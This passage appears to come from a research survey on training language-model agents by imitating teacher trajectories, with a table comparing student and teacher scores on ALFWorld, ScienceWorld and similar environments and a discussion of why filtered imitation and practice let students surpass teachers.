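It is often said that a student cannot outperform its teacher. Several agents have done so, some by imitation alone:

| Student | Environment | Teacher | After imitation | After own experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ALFWorld | 67.5 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | BabyAI | 72.8 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | TextCraft | 77.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 86.2 | |
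| Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld | 45.0 | 48.4 | |
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 66.1 | |
| Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld | 45.0 | 46.4 | 65.9 |

The teacher column gives GPT-4-Turbo's own scores where the student is Llama-2-7B, and Qwen-Plus's where the student is a Qwen3 model. The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is only approximate, because crowdworkers also contributed to Xi and colleagues' trajectories.

Filtering out the teacher's failures makes this possible, as it did for AgentLM, but how well the student can do depends on which tasks the teacher fails and how consistently. Suppose one teacher has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on average. Given enough attempts, the first can supply a correct trajectory for every task, so a student that imitates those trajectories perfectly could approach 100%.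 The second supplies no correct trajectories for the tasks it fails, so its student can exceed 50% only by generalising from the others. The limit on filtered imitation is therefore closer to the share of tasks the teacher can solve at least once in many attempts than to its average score.

Without a filter for correctness, a student is more likely to be limited to its teacher's average performance. SERA didn't check that repairs were correct, and its students performed worse than their teachers. In on-policy distillation, a student gets the best possible score by copying the teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

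Some of the students' wins over the teacher also depend on how well the researchers prompted it. GPT-4 scored 78% on ALFWorld in AgentTuning's tests, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 67.5% in Xi and colleagues' tests. In Song and colleagues' tests of ETO, GPT-4 scored only 42.9% on familiar tasks and 38.1% on new ones. The versions, prompts and test sets differed, but a student that had learned the environment's commands would have looked far better against GPT-4's scores in the ETO tests than against its 78% in AgentTuning.

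The students' larger leads came after they had practised. Qwen3-4B finished one point above Qwen-Plus on ScienceWorld with imitation alone, and 21 points above it after State2State and reinforcement learning. But practice doesn't guarantee a lead. Llama-2-7B gained 20 points on TextCraft and was still 13 behind GPT-4-Turbo, and on Wordle it stayed at 12% while GPT-4-Turbo solved 88%.
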